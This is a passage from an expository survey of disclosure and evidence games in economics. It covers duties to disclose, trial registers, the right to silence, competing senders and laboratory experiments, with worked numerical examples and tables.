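The conclusion about sellers also assumes that they know no more than buyers before they investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* points out that owners often do know more. A duty to disclose then no longer leads to the best outcome, and under some conditions voluntary disclosure does better. For example, an owner who has reason to think his house is sounder than most may pay for a survey just to prove it, even if the survey is no use to anyone else. A duty to disclose doesn't deter him, because he expects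 a good result.

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, weigh the same two effects for dangerous products. For any given level of knowledge among firms, consumers are better off if firms must disclose what they know. But firms learn more about the risks when they may keep quiet about bad results, so voluntary disclosure could be better for society. The same holds if firms are liable only for harm caused by negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product does, they find that the two rules are equivalent, because consumers who will be fully compensated have no reason to pay less for a riskier product, and so firms don't care whether consumers know the risk.

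### Clinical trials

A drug company may run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. In response, regulators and journals mainly require companies to register trials before they start and to post the results on a public register. According to Dal-Ré (2024), these are the two most widely required or recommended measures for making trials transparent.

Dahm, González and Porteiro, in *Trials, tricks and transparency*, show that a compulsory register of trials is enough to bring out the results, even if companies can choose whether to post them. Once doctors know that a trial took place, they read a missing result as a bad one, and the argument for unraveling applies. But a register also shows when a company has run no trial. In the uniform example, a sender who registers a trial reveals everything and gets 1/2 minus the cost of the trial on average, while one who registers nothing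 gets 1/2. He therefore runs no trial, just as he would under a duty to disclose.

*Trials, Tricks and Transparency* treats this deterrent effect as the drawback of full transparency, and concludes that a voluntary database of results without a compulsory register is in principle the better tool. It gives qualified support to a register for the case where doctors cannot correctly anticipate whether companies run trials.

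The uniform example suggests why the support is qualified. Suppose doctors take silence to mean that there was no trial, and so estimate 1/2. Without a register, the company runs a trial at a cost of 0.1, because having the results gains it 1/8 on average, and hides any value below 1/2. The doctors overrate every hidden drug, and their average loss is 1/24. With a register, the company runs no trial and the loss is 1/12, so even doctors this naive are better informed without the register. If the company would have run the trial anyway, perhaps because it needs the results for its own decisions, the register cuts the doctors' loss from 1/24 to 0.

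### When the sender chooses what to find out

In the uniform example, the sender learns either everything or nothing, at a fixed cost. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) lets him choose how finely to investigate, with finer information costing more. He may then pay a fee to have the result certified, and the receiver sees only certified results. In this model, she never gains from being able to watch him investigate, and she is worse off whenever he would have learned something in secret. When she watches, he can show her that he has learned nothing, so he chooses not to investigate, even though he would be tempted to do so in secret.

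Whitmeyer and Zhang also find that the receiver never prefers free certification and may gain from a fee. Suppose certification is free and the sender hides his worst result. The receiver's estimate after silence must then equal that result's value. But the sender could secretly refine the result into one slightly better and one slightly worse, then show the better and hide the worse. The gain would exceed the cost of a small refinement, so no such result can be part of an equilibrium, and the sender learns nothing. With a fee, a slightly better result is not worth certifying, so the sender has no reason to refine the one he hides.

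When learning is almost free, he finds out only whether the value is high enough to be worth certifying. With uniform values and a fee of γ, that bar is 2γ, and the receiver's loss is close to

[(2γ)³ + (1−2γ)³]/12

At a fee of 0.1 this is 0.043. At a fee of 1/4 it is 1/48, a quarter of her loss with free certification. At a fee of 1/2 or more, he certifies nothing and she learns nothing.

In *Test Design*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) also expect simple pass-fail certificates to dominate when sellers choose the information. They find that a planner could inform the market better and reduce spending on tests by raising the standard for a pass.

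The effect of compelled disclosure depends on what the sender can prove as well as on what he must reveal. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, gives an example in which the state is either good or bad, with a 1/4 chance of being good. The sender can secretly learn anything about the state for free. The receiver takes no action if she thinks the chance of a good state is below 0.4, a middle action if it is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and a high action if it is at least 0.8. The sender's payoffs from these are 0, 1 and 3.

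If he could prove exactly what he had learned, he would choose a test that leaves the chance at either 0 or 0.8. A chance of 0.8 is just enough for her to take the high action, so this test persuades her as often as possible. Now suppose he can prove only that the chance is at least 0.5. If she took this proof to mean 0.8, he could secretly run an easier test that left the chance at 0.7 and get the same proof more often. So she assumes the chance is only 0.5, the lowest the proof allows. He then chooses a test that leaves the chance at 0 or 0.5.

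The table shows how the outcome changes with what he can prove. Escudé doesn't specify the receiver's payoffs, but suppose that when the chance of a good state is p, she gets p − 0.4 from the middle action and 2p − 1.2 from the high one.

| What the sender can prove | Chance of a good state after his test | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what he learned | 0 or 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.125 |
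| Only that the chance is at least 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| That it is at least 0.5, or at least 0.9 | 0 or 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.167 |
| Only that the state is certainly good | 0 or 1 | 0.75 | 0.200 |

A duty to report everything truthfully would produce the outcome in the first row, which is the best one for the sender. The receiver does best if only conclusive proof counts, because the sender then has to learn the state to have any chance of persuading her. Escudé proves that such a rule always leads the sender to learn the state and reveal it, provided that proving it would bring him more than saying nothing at the outset.

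Secrecy does not always help the receiver. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart give an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer will buy only if she is at least 75% sure it is good. The seller secretly runs as many tests as he can and shows her one favourable result if he has any. The buyer expects this, so he needs a more demanding test to persuade her. He still sells two thirds of the time, as he would if he had to run one public test and disclose the result. She gains nothing on average in either case.

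The receiver may also have the power to learn what the sender stands to gain from his advice. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), making the sender's motives transparent never weakens his incentive to pass on what he knows, but it weakens his incentive to gather information in the first place.

### Asking only some of the time

The receiver can compel evidence at some times and leave disclosure to the sender at others. In the United States, the authorities rank patients waiting for a liver by a score based on laboratory results. Transplant centres must update the score every seven days for the sickest patients, and after one month, three months or a year for others, but they may also update it sooner. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, point to records showing that centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority but wait until the deadline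 to report those that lower it.

They model this as a two-period problem in which the patient's condition may change. The receiver commits to a schedule of requests and a decision rule, but she cannot tell a sender who has run no test from one who is hiding a result. If her requests ignore earlier results, he may run tests she did not ask for and show her only the favourable ones. Where he would gain from doing so, her best schedule is biased, and she is more likely to ask for new evidence after a report that favours him. One reason seems to be that a low-priority patient will volunteer news that he has become sicker, but a high-priority one won't volunteer news that he has recovered.

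A receiver may need to ignore accurate evidence. Suppose that a patient's condition stays the same with probability 0.8, that a correct decision is worth 1 to the receiver, and that every test costs her 0.3. A second test would correct her decision one time in five, so it is worth only 0.2 and she would rather not have it. But once she sees a result, she wants to use it, so a sender who can test for free will run the second test whenever the first went against him. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez show that she can prevent such a sender from doing this only by committing to disregard whatever he reports in a period when she asked for nothing.

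### The right to silence

The most contested limit on compulsion is a criminal suspect's right to say nothing, together with the American ban on holding that silence against him. Hart and colleagues, who would lift the ban, point to England, where under an Act of 1994 a suspect may harm his defence if he doesn't mention under questioning something he later relies on in court. They see this rule as both allowing an inference from silence and giving suspects who tell the whole truth an advantage over those who tell part of it.

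Seidmann and Stein argue in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (2000) that the right protects the credibility of people who tell the truth, because it gives the guilty an alternative to lying. If silence counts against a guilty suspect, he will make up an innocent story, and juries will then trust such stories less, including the true ones. Jeremy Bentham had argued against the right in the 1820s, saying that only the guilty benefit from silence because innocent people want to speak. Seidmann and Stein accept that the innocent usually speak, but reject his conclusion.

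In their model, a witness has met the suspect once. The witness never lies, but may be unable to tell the crime apart from one innocent occasion, and the suspect doesn't know which occasion that is. An innocent suspect can safely say when he met the witness. A guilty suspect can claim they met on an innocent occasion, but the jury convicts him if the witness rules that occasion out.

Here is an example that fits the model. Suppose the jury convicts if it is at least 90% sure of guilt, and there is no reward for confessing. The police hold 90 guilty suspects and some innocent ones who met the witness on occasions A, B, C or D, with 5 on A and 20 on each of the others. The witness confuses the crime with A 40% of the time, and with each of the others 20% of the time.

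With a right to silence, guilty suspects keep quiet. If the witness can't tell the crime from A, the jury is 95% sure of guilt (90/95) and convicts. If he confuses it with B, C or D, the jury is only 82% sure (90/110) and acquits. A silent guilty suspect therefore goes free 60% of the time, and would go free less often if he lied. Only innocent suspects speak, so the jury believes everyone who does.

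Without the right to silence, the jury convicts anyone who is silent, so guilty suspects lie. In equilibrium, half of them claim A and the rest spread their claims over the other occasions. When the witness can't rule out a claim of A, the jury is exactly 90% sure of guilt, and it convicts half the time. Guilty suspects now go free only 20% of the time. But the jury convicts, on average, 1 of the 5 innocent suspects who met the witness on A.

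| Innocent suspects at A, and at each of B, C and D | Convictions with the right | Convictions without the right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 (weak evidence) | None | 54 guilty |
| 5 and 20 (intermediate) | 36 guilty | 72 guilty, 1 innocent |
| 5 and 5 (strong) | 72 guilty, 1 innocent | 72 guilty, 1 innocent |

Seidmann and Stein find that, in general, the right to silence helps only the guilty when the evidence is weak and protects innocent suspects when the evidence is of intermediate strength. When the evidence is strong, the right makes no difference, because silence would lead to certain conviction.

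The two sides make different assumptions about whether suspects can lie. In the model of Hart and colleagues, a suspect can withhold genuine evidence but cannot make anything up, so the right to silence has no lies to discourage. In Seidmann and Stein's model, a guilty suspect can tell a false story that may not be disproved at trial.

When suspects can lie, the right to silence can protect the innocent, but this does not mean that the jury decides better. A jury that convicts only when it is at least 90% sure of guilt must regard convicting an innocent person as nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. In the intermediate case, the jury makes 54 wrongful acquittals with the right. Without it, the jury makes 18 wrongful acquittals and one wrongful conviction, which together count as 27 wrongful acquittals. No rule the jury could announce would bring the total below 27. Leshem (2009),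 in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, proves a similar result in a related model. Whenever the right changes what suspects do, the jury's payoff falls, because the right keeps the jury from using information.

The case for the right to silence therefore depends on whether society shares the jury's standard. Mialon (2005), in *An economic theory of the Fifth Amendment*, concludes that the right can improve welfare only if juries are unduly biased against defendants, and that where the right exists, requiring the prosecution to share its evidence always improves welfare. Someone who thinks that even a 90% standard puts too little weight on the innocent could support the right for the same reason. Seidmann and Stein's analysis implies that a higher standard of proof would also protect the innocent, but they reply that it would let more of the guilty go free.

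Scholars also dispute how well the model describes real suspects. The legal scholar Bibas objects that it predicts that suspects will stay silent, whereas roughly 80 to 90% talk to the police. Seidmann and Stein attribute much of this to mistakes made under pressure, and note that suspects with lawyers use the right to silence more often. *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (Seidmann 2005) reports that the best data reject competing models but not this one. The model predicts that the right can lower the conviction rate without changing the confession rate.

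Leshem drops the assumption that the innocent can always speak safely. An honest suspect may misremember where he was, or have an alibi he can't back up at trial, so he may prefer silence even without a right to it. In that case the right helps him directly, since the jury can't convict a silent suspect unless other evidence points to him. The risk of speaking also helps explain why some suspects in England still say nothing.

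### Powers the receiver cannot give up

In the uniform example, a duty to disclose hurts the receiver because the sender knows how she will use it. If he has proof, she will make him show it. If he has none, she will find that out and pay him 1/2, since she no longer has reason to be sceptical. Each response is best for her at that point, but together they leave him no reason to learn.

The receiver could avoid this if she could bind herself. She could give up the power to compel, so that she can no longer tell an ignorant sender from one who is hiding something. Or she could keep the power and promise to pay less than 0.4 to anyone without proof. The sender would then learn the value and show it, because this gives him 0.4 after costs, and she would never have to pay the low price. But the promise works only if something holds her to it, because if she did meet an ignorant sender, she would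 think him worth 1/2 and want to pay that.

A power can hurt the receiver when the sender acts before she does and she cannot commit to not using it. A legislature can decline to pass a disclosure law, but an inspector with a standing right to search a firm's files cannot easily convince the firm that he won't look. Similarly, the certifier with a cheap test was worse off for having it, because makers with proof left the testing to her.

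Liu, Bernhardt and Câmara (2023), in *Extracting surplus by walking away from acquiring information*, study a buyer who can investigate a product after seeing its price. The buyer gains from being able to commit not to investigate if the price is too high. A buyer who can't make that promise may not need it when investigating is costly, because the seller can see that investigating would not be worth the expense.

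## Do several interested senders inform the receiver better than one?

A receiver who cannot compel disclosure, run tests or commit herself in advance may still be able to hear from someone who wants the opposite decision. Courts hear both parties, and planning authorities usually hear from objectors as well as developers. How well a rival sender makes up for the powers she lacks depends on what he knows and how difficult or expensive it is for him to show it.

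### When every mistake hurts somebody

Suppose again that a seller's product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, but that the buyer is naive. She infers nothing from silence and pays 2.5 whenever nobody proves the quality. If the seller is her only source, he proves a quality of 3 or 4 and stays silent about 1 or 2, so she overpays for poor products. Now suppose there is also a competitor who knows the quality, can prove it for free, and wants the price to be low. The competitor proves a quality of 1 or 2 and the seller still proves 3 or 4, so the buyer pays the right price for every product.

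Milgrom and Roberts found that rivalry can reduce or even remove the receiver's need for sophistication if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. If her estimate is too low, one sender gains by proving the truth, and if it is too high, the other does. Rivalry can also make up for her ignorance of the subject. For example, if she has never heard of a safety test, the side that its result favours will tell her about it.

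For competition to help the receiver, the senders' interests must conflict over the fact in question. Two sellers of similar products are rivals, but neither wants buyers to learn of a danger that both products share. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition is not enough in general when the receiver is naive or badly informed. Competition may even make buyers less careful. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment in which sellers disclosed more under competition, but buyers became more naive, which offset the gain.

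Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also inform the receiver when she wants what is best for the senders, as an arbitrator might. If she aims to maximize the sum of their payoffs, any mistake lowers that sum, so at least one sender loses and has a reason to prove the truth.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) includes a benchmark in which two senders with opposed interests both know the facts and can prove them at no cost, and the receiver chooses between two actions. In every equilibrium she decides as she would with full information, so adding the second sender never makes her worse off.

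For example, suppose a planning authority gains θ from approving a project and 0 from rejecting it, where θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The developer wants approval whenever θ is above −0.5. If he is the only sender, there is an equilibrium in which he proves θ only when it is below −0.5. The authority then approves every other project, because their average value is 0.25. She wrongly approves the quarter of projects with θ between −0.5 and 0, and her average payoff is 0.1875. An objector who wants approval only when θ is above 0.1 would prove θ for each of those projects. The authority's average payoff would then rise to 0.25, the most she could get.

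The rival's help can reduce the three parties' combined gain. At θ = −0.1, the authority loses 0.1 from approval. If the developer's gain is θ + 0.5 and the objector's is θ − 0.1, the developer gains 0.4 and the objector loses 0.2. Approval would therefore produce a total gain of 0.1, but the objector's proof leads the authority to reject the project.

The guarantee also depends on senders being unable to lie. Sanesi and Vaccari find that when senders can misreport at a cost, a sufficiently sceptical receiver may do better with one sender than with two.

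Senders need not be able to prove every fact, however. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study speakers who take turns and can prove only some of their claims. They find that surprisingly little proof is needed to inform the receiver when she knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict. A simple case suggests why. Suppose a seller who can prove nothing names a value. The buyer believes him unless his competitor refutes the claim, and then she pays the lowest price the evidence allows. The competitor cannot refute a true claim, so if he can always refute an exaggerated one, the seller does best to name the true value. The competitor only needs to be able to prove that the value is lower than the seller claimed.

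### When a rival may have no evidence

The most demanding assumption is that both rivals know the same facts, because a sender cannot correct a mistake he does not recognize.

The earlier example of uncertain evidence can be extended to two senders, each of whom independently has proof of the same value with probability 3/4. If both want a high estimate, they act like a single sender who has proof with probability 15/16. If one wants a high estimate and the other a low one, the receiver's estimate is 1/2 when both stay silent. When they have proof, the first sender shows any value above 1/2 and the second shows any value below it, so each value is revealed with probability 3/4.

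The table compares a sceptical receiver, who draws the correct inference from silence, with a trusting one, who always estimates 1/2 when nobody shows anything.

| Senders | Sceptical receiver's loss | Trusting receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0370 | 0.0521 |
| Two who both want a high estimate | 0.0133 | 0.0443 |
| Two who want opposite things | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |

The sceptical receiver does better with two allies than with two opponents. Allies give her two chances to see any value above 0.2, and if neither shows her anything, she infers that the value is low. With opponents, only one of the two ever wants to show a given value. The trusting receiver does far better with opponents than with allies, and with opponents she does as well as the sceptical receiver. Her loss is then 1/48, the same as with one sender under an enforceable duty to disclose, so in this example adding an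 opposed sender works as well as compelling a single one.

Each opponent nevertheless discloses less than he would alone, and *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* proves that this holds generally when the senders would see the same evidence and can show it for free. In the example, a sender who wants a high estimate shows values above 1/3 when he is alone but only values above 1/2 when he has an opponent. Silence from both looks less bad for him because the opponent may be hiding a high value. If the opponent seldom has proof, the receiver sees some values less often than with one sender. When the opponent has proof with probability 1/4, the sender's threshold is about 0.366, so the receiver sees values between 0.333 and 0.366 only a quarter of the time instead of three quarters. The receiver's loss still falls, to 0.0335, but a receiver who cared mainly about values in that range could prefer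 to hear one sender.

### When showing or hiding evidence is costly

The main model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* differs in two ways. First, each sender has his own evidence, which is independent of the other senders' evidence given the truth. Second, a sender may face a cost for showing evidence or for concealing it. A concealment cost may be a fine, such as the $70 million the American road-safety regulator fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. The results depend on which of the two costs is larger.

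*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) uses a theorem to explain the effect of a second sender. The theorem is that when two people disagree about how likely something is, each expects new evidence, on average, to move the other's belief towards his own. A sender who hides evidence creates such a disagreement because he knows something the receiver doesn't.

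Suppose a claim is either true or false, and the sender wants the receiver to think it as likely as possible. If he is silent, she puts the chance at 0.4. Consider three cases, and in each the sender who is just indifferent between showing his evidence and hiding it:

- Showing evidence costs 0.3. The indifferent sender has evidence that puts the chance at 0.7, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- Hiding evidence costs 0.1. The indifferent sender has evidence that puts the chance at 0.3, since 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.
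- Neither costs anything. The indifferent sender has evidence that puts the chance at 0.4, so he and the receiver agree.

A second source now reveals the truth half the time and otherwise reveals nothing. If the sender shows his evidence, he and the receiver agree, so he expects the second source to leave her estimate unchanged on average. If he hides it, the second source can change the average he expects. The sender who believes 0.7 expects her estimate to average 0.7 when the truth comes out and 0.4 when it doesn't, or 0.55 overall. That is more than the 0.4 he would get by showing his evidence, so he now hides it. The sender who believes 0.3 expects an average of 0.35 after silence, or 0.25 after the cost of hiding. He would get 0.3 by showing his evidence, so he shows it. The sender who believes 0.4 still expects 0.4 either way.

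A second sender works like this source, except that he also reacts to the first sender. When concealment is costly, each sender's disclosure encourages the other's, so the receiver gains from both the second sender's evidence and the first sender's greater openness. When disclosure is costly, more disclosure by one sender discourages disclosure by the other. When neither is costly, each sender behaves as he would alone, and the receiver gains the second sender's evidence with no offsetting loss. These effects are the same whether the senders are allies or opponents, so free-riding does not explain why one sender's disclosure can discourage the other's.

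### How a second sender can hurt the receiver

When disclosure is costly, a second sender can discourage the first from disclosing, and this loss can outweigh what the second contributes. The abstract example in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* could describe a lawsuit. A judge must estimate the chance that a factory caused a spill, which is 1/2 before any evidence. The residents want a high estimate and the factory's owner wants a low one. Each side has evidence with probability 0.8. Taken alone, that evidence puts the chance at 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0. If the factory is to blame, these results have probabilities 0.3, 0.49, 0.21 and 0. If it is not, they have probabilities 0, 0.21, 0.49 and 0.3. Disclosing evidence costs a side 0.36, on a scale where moving the estimate from 0 to 1 is worth 1.

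Suppose first that only the residents can produce evidence. In the judge's best equilibrium, they produce results of 1 and 0.7 and hide the others, and she estimates 0.307 when they are silent. Producing a result of 0.7 gives them 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, slightly more than the 0.307 they get by staying silent. The judge's expected loss is 0.186.

Now let the owner produce evidence too. He produces conclusive proof of innocence if he has it, because that is worth more than it costs. Residents with a result of 0.7 then reconsider:

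1. If they produce it, they still expect an estimate of 0.7 on average, or 0.34 after the cost.
2. If they stay silent, the judge's estimate is 0.307 before she hears from the owner, so she thinks there is a 17% chance that he will prove his innocence.
3. The residents, who believe 0.7, think the chance is only 7%.
4. If he produces nothing, she raises her estimate to 0.368. The residents expect this 93% of the time, so silence is worth 0.341 to them.

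The residents now do better by about 0.001 if they stay silent, so they hide the result. The owner hides a result of 0.3 for the same reason. In the only equilibrium, each side produces only conclusive proof, and the judge's loss rises to 0.19, which is more than if she had heard either side alone.

| Who can produce evidence | Cost of producing it | Judge's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 0 or 0.36 | 0.186 |
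| Both sides | 0 | 0.145 |
| Both sides | 0.36 | 0.190 |
| Both sides, but the owner has evidence with probability 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.165 |
| Both sides | 0.38 | 0.186 |

The last two rows show the other surprising results. With one sender, the judge would welcome a better-informed sender or cheaper disclosure, provided she gets her best equilibrium in each case. With two senders, either change can hurt her. When the owner has evidence with probability 0.77, residents with a result of 0.7 still find it worth producing. When that probability rises to 0.8, the owner is slightly more likely to speak, so those residents stop producing their result, and the judge's loss jumps from 0.165 to 0.19.

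At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the owner never produces anything. An owner who can prove his innocence expects the judge's estimate to average 0.373 if he keeps quiet, so lowering it to 0 is not worth 0.38. The residents then behave as if they were alone, and the judge's loss is 0.186. When the cost falls to 0.36, the owner produces his proof, and the residents stop producing their weaker evidence.

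The harm in this example is small and arises because the residents were already almost indifferent. The theory shows that a second sender can hurt the receiver when disclosure is costly, but not that this usually happens.

### Why the two results are consistent

Sanesi and Vaccari's guarantee requires a sender who corrects any mistake that hurts him. If a correction costs him 0.36, he will not correct mistakes that hurt him by less. In the lawsuit, unlike in their benchmark, neither side is sure to know the truth, but this alone does not make the rival harmful. When evidence is free for both sides, adding the rival lowers the judge's loss from 0.186 to 0.145.

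The cost of showing proof can cancel the benefit of adding an opposing sender, even when both senders know everything. In the earlier example, where this cost is 1/6, a lone sender hides values below 1/3. If an opponent has the same proof and cost, an interval of the same width stays hidden, for example the values from 1/3 to 2/3. The receiver's loss is 1/324 in both cases. A naive receiver would still gain from the opponent, because she no longer needs to work out what silence means.

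The results in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* require independent evidence and payoffs that rise or fall in proportion to the receiver's estimate. With other payoffs, the effects of the two kinds of cost can reverse.

Where the conditions hold, the value of adding another sender depends on the rules he faces. Adding one is safest where the law punishes suppression, as it does for American prosecutors who withhold evidence that favours the defendant. It is riskier in litigation where each side must pay heavily to prepare its documents. The same reasoning applies when the second source is the receiver's own research. If disclosure is costly for the sender, a free but limited chance to investigate can leave the receiver worse off, and she may prefer to give it up before the sender decides what to show.

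## How do people and firms behave in practice?

The theory assumes that senders and receivers can follow each other's reasoning and care only about their own payoffs. Economists have tested it mostly by paying students to play disclosure games in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows what evidence each sender holds. There is less evidence about firms, because outsiders seldom know what a firm has withheld.

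### Are receivers sceptical enough of silence?

In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), receivers thought too well of senders who told them nothing, and senders responded by hiding unfavourable evidence. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) lists the failure of unraveling among the robust findings of experiments on verifiable evidence.

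A few naive receivers are enough to stop unraveling early. Suppose a product's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and every seller can prove it for free. A share n of buyers pay 1/2 whenever they see no proof, and the rest draw the correct inference. A seller doesn't know which kind of buyer he faces, so at the disclosure threshold t the average price for silence equals t:

t = n·(1/2) + (1−n)·(t/2), which gives t = n/(1+n)

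Sellers hide the lowest eleventh of values if one buyer in ten is naive, and the lowest third if half are, the same share as in the example where a quarter of senders had no evidence.

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) reports that, in earlier experiments, senders revealed more when they played repeatedly and got feedback. The paper also cites a 2015 experiment on costly disclosure by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann. Subjects in that experiment followed the theory more often when it predicted that they would conceal their type than when it predicted that they would reveal it.

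### Hiding evidence and choosing it

A sender with more evidence than he can show has less need to stay silent, because he can pick the best of it. Farina and colleagues compared silence and selective disclosure as ways of misleading a receiver in an experiment with 414 students in New York.

In each round, the sender saw the colour of an urn, which was equally likely to be red or yellow, and some lettered balls drawn from it. In the red urn, 45% of the balls had an A and 10% had a D. In the yellow urn, these shares were reversed, and the shares of B and C were in between. The sender could show the receiver at most one ball in some versions of the game and at most three in others. He had either as many balls as he could show, or 10, or 50. The receiver knew how many he had, and stated how likely she thought the urn was to be red. He earned more the higher her answer, and she earned more on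 average the more accurate it was. Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds, and the results cover the last 15.

Senders who could show all their balls showed only about two thirds of them. In theory, a sender can hide a D, since the receiver should assume the worst about a missing ball, but these senders hid more than that. Senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from nearly always had good ones to show, and they showed at least 95% of the number allowed.

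Receivers understood that senders chose which ball to show, but didn't correct for it enough. If the sender has one ball and shows an A, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82, and receivers' average answer was also 0.82. A sender with 50 balls can almost always find an A, whichever urn they came from, so if every sender shows his best ball, the chance of red after an A is about 0.50. Receivers' average answer was 0.64. Some senders held back good balls when the urn was yellow, which raised the chance of red after an A slightly above 0.50. But even allowing for what senders actually did, receivers who saw one ball out of 50 overestimated the chance of red by about 10 percentage points.

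Receivers made errors of similar size when senders stayed silent, overestimating by 10 to 15 points. When senders showed all their balls, the average error was at most 5 points in either direction. Selection did more harm overall because receivers faced it in nearly every round of the games with 10 or 50 balls. They faced complete silence or a partial report less often in the games where senders could show everything.

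The next table gives the correlation between the colour of the urn and the receiver's answer, which is 0 if she learns nothing and 1 if she always knows the colour. The middle column gives the correlation she could have achieved, given how senders actually behaved, if she had made no mistakes.

| Balls the sender could show | Predicted | What senders conveyed | What receivers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
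| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The theory holds that some choice over what to show can make a sender's evidence more informative, while too much makes it nearly worthless. Senders' behaviour fits this when they can show three balls: they conveyed more when choosing from 10 balls than when they had only three, and much less when choosing from 50. However, receivers gained almost nothing from the extra information at 10 and lost a lot at 50. This is a reason to be cautious about letting senders choose freely, even where a perfectly rational receiver would benefit.

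When the sender had 10 balls, letting him show more evidence raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls there was no gain, although the theory predicts a modest one.

Senders also conveyed more than predicted when they had 50 balls. Most showed their best balls whatever the urn's colour, as the theory predicts. But in every version a minority, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, showed their best balls when the urn was red and often their worst when it was yellow. They made up 17% of senders in the game with three balls out of 50, and they earned 51 points a round on average, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best. Senders could not lie, since the balls were real, so this minority seem to have disliked misleading people even with true evidence.

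### Does it matter who picks the fact to check?

Glazer and Rubinstein's models imply that a receiver who can examine only one fact may do equally well whether she or the sender picks it. In the hiring example, the best rule in both cases is to demand one score of at least 2/3. Burdea and colleagues tested a similar problem with 540 students at the University of Nottingham.

The sender received two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9. In one version, his hand was good if the numbers added up to at least 11. He told the receiver what the cards were, truthfully or not, and she then saw one of them. In some sessions he picked the card and in others she did. She won a point if she accepted a good hand or rejected a bad one, and he won a point whenever she accepted. She could not commit to a rule. Students played 30 rounds in fixed roles with changing partners.

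Of the 81 possible hands, 36 are good, so a receiver who rejects every hand is right 56% of the time. Her best rule is to accept any hand that contains a 7 or higher. She then wrongly accepts 12 bad hands and wrongly rejects 3 good ones, so she is right 81% of the time. Both games have an equilibrium with this outcome.

There are also worse equilibria. If the sender picks the card to check, there is one in which the decision-maker learns nothing useful and rejects everyone. If she picks, she can always ignore what he says, look at a card at random and accept a 6 or higher, which makes her right 75% of the time. So in theory she has a reason to keep control of the check.

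It made little difference who picked what was examined. Receivers were right 77% of the time when the sender picked and 78% when the receiver picked. In a second version, where a total of 9 was enough, they were right 83% and 87% of the time. Neither gap is statistically significant, but each version had only eight independent groups of players, so the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage. Receivers fell significantly short of the best equilibrium when senders picked, but not significantly short when receivers picked. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that it matters little who picks, but it doesn't establish that receivers gain nothing from picking.

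The two groups of receivers reached these similar results in different ways. When senders chose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96% of the time, and receivers judged mainly by how high it was. Receivers who picked the card themselves checked the higher of the two claims only 65% of the time, and accepted mainly if the card matched the claim. When the sender claimed a good hand, these receivers caught him misreporting the card 30% of the time, and then nearly always rejected him.

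The figures below compare the number of mistakes under the two approaches, calculated from the acceptance rates over 1,440 rounds in the version with a total of 11.

| Hand | Rounds | Mistakes when the sender picked | Mistakes when the receiver picked | Mistakes under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, with a 7 or higher | 218 | 148 | 96 | 218 |
| Good, with no card above 6 | 51 | 29 | 16 | 51 |
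| Bad, with no card above 6 | 591 | 82 | 135 | 0 |
| Good, with a 7 or higher | 580 | 76 | 67 | 0 |
| Total | 1,440 | 335 | 314 | 269 |

Auditing exposed more senders who had one high card and lied about the other. Receivers also accepted more senders with two poor cards under auditing, because they tended to accept a 4 or a 5 if the sender had reported it honestly. These errors did receivers little harm, since a sender who claimed a good hand and passed the check was often telling the truth.

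Receivers could have done better by following Glazer and Rubinstein's advice. Against the senders they faced, they would have been right 85% of the time if they had always checked the card with the higher claim, and accepted only when the sender claimed a good hand and that card was truthfully reported as 7 or more. They would have been right 79% of the time if they had checked a card at random and accepted whenever the sender claimed a good hand and the checked card matched the claim. The students were therefore wrong about random checks, and the theory was right that receivers gain nothing from them in a problem of this kind.

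Burdea and colleagues also ran sessions in which the receiver saw neither card. Senders with bad hands admitted it about one time in eight when the total needed was 11, so their claims carried a little information. A receiver who made the best use of it would have been right 63% of the time. Real receivers were right 52% of the time, slightly less often than if they had rejected everyone. Evidence helped receivers mainly because of what the card showed, since it did not make senders with bad hands much more honest.

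### Does the receiver gain from committing to a rule?

Theorems by Hart and colleagues, among others, imply that a receiver gains nothing from commitment when every sender wants the highest reward and can show all his evidence. Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested this in a simple game of that kind. One participant set another's reward, which she wanted to match to the quality of his work. In one condition, she set it after seeing whatever evidence he chose to show. In the other, she committed beforehand to a reward for each piece of evidence he might show and a reward for showing none.

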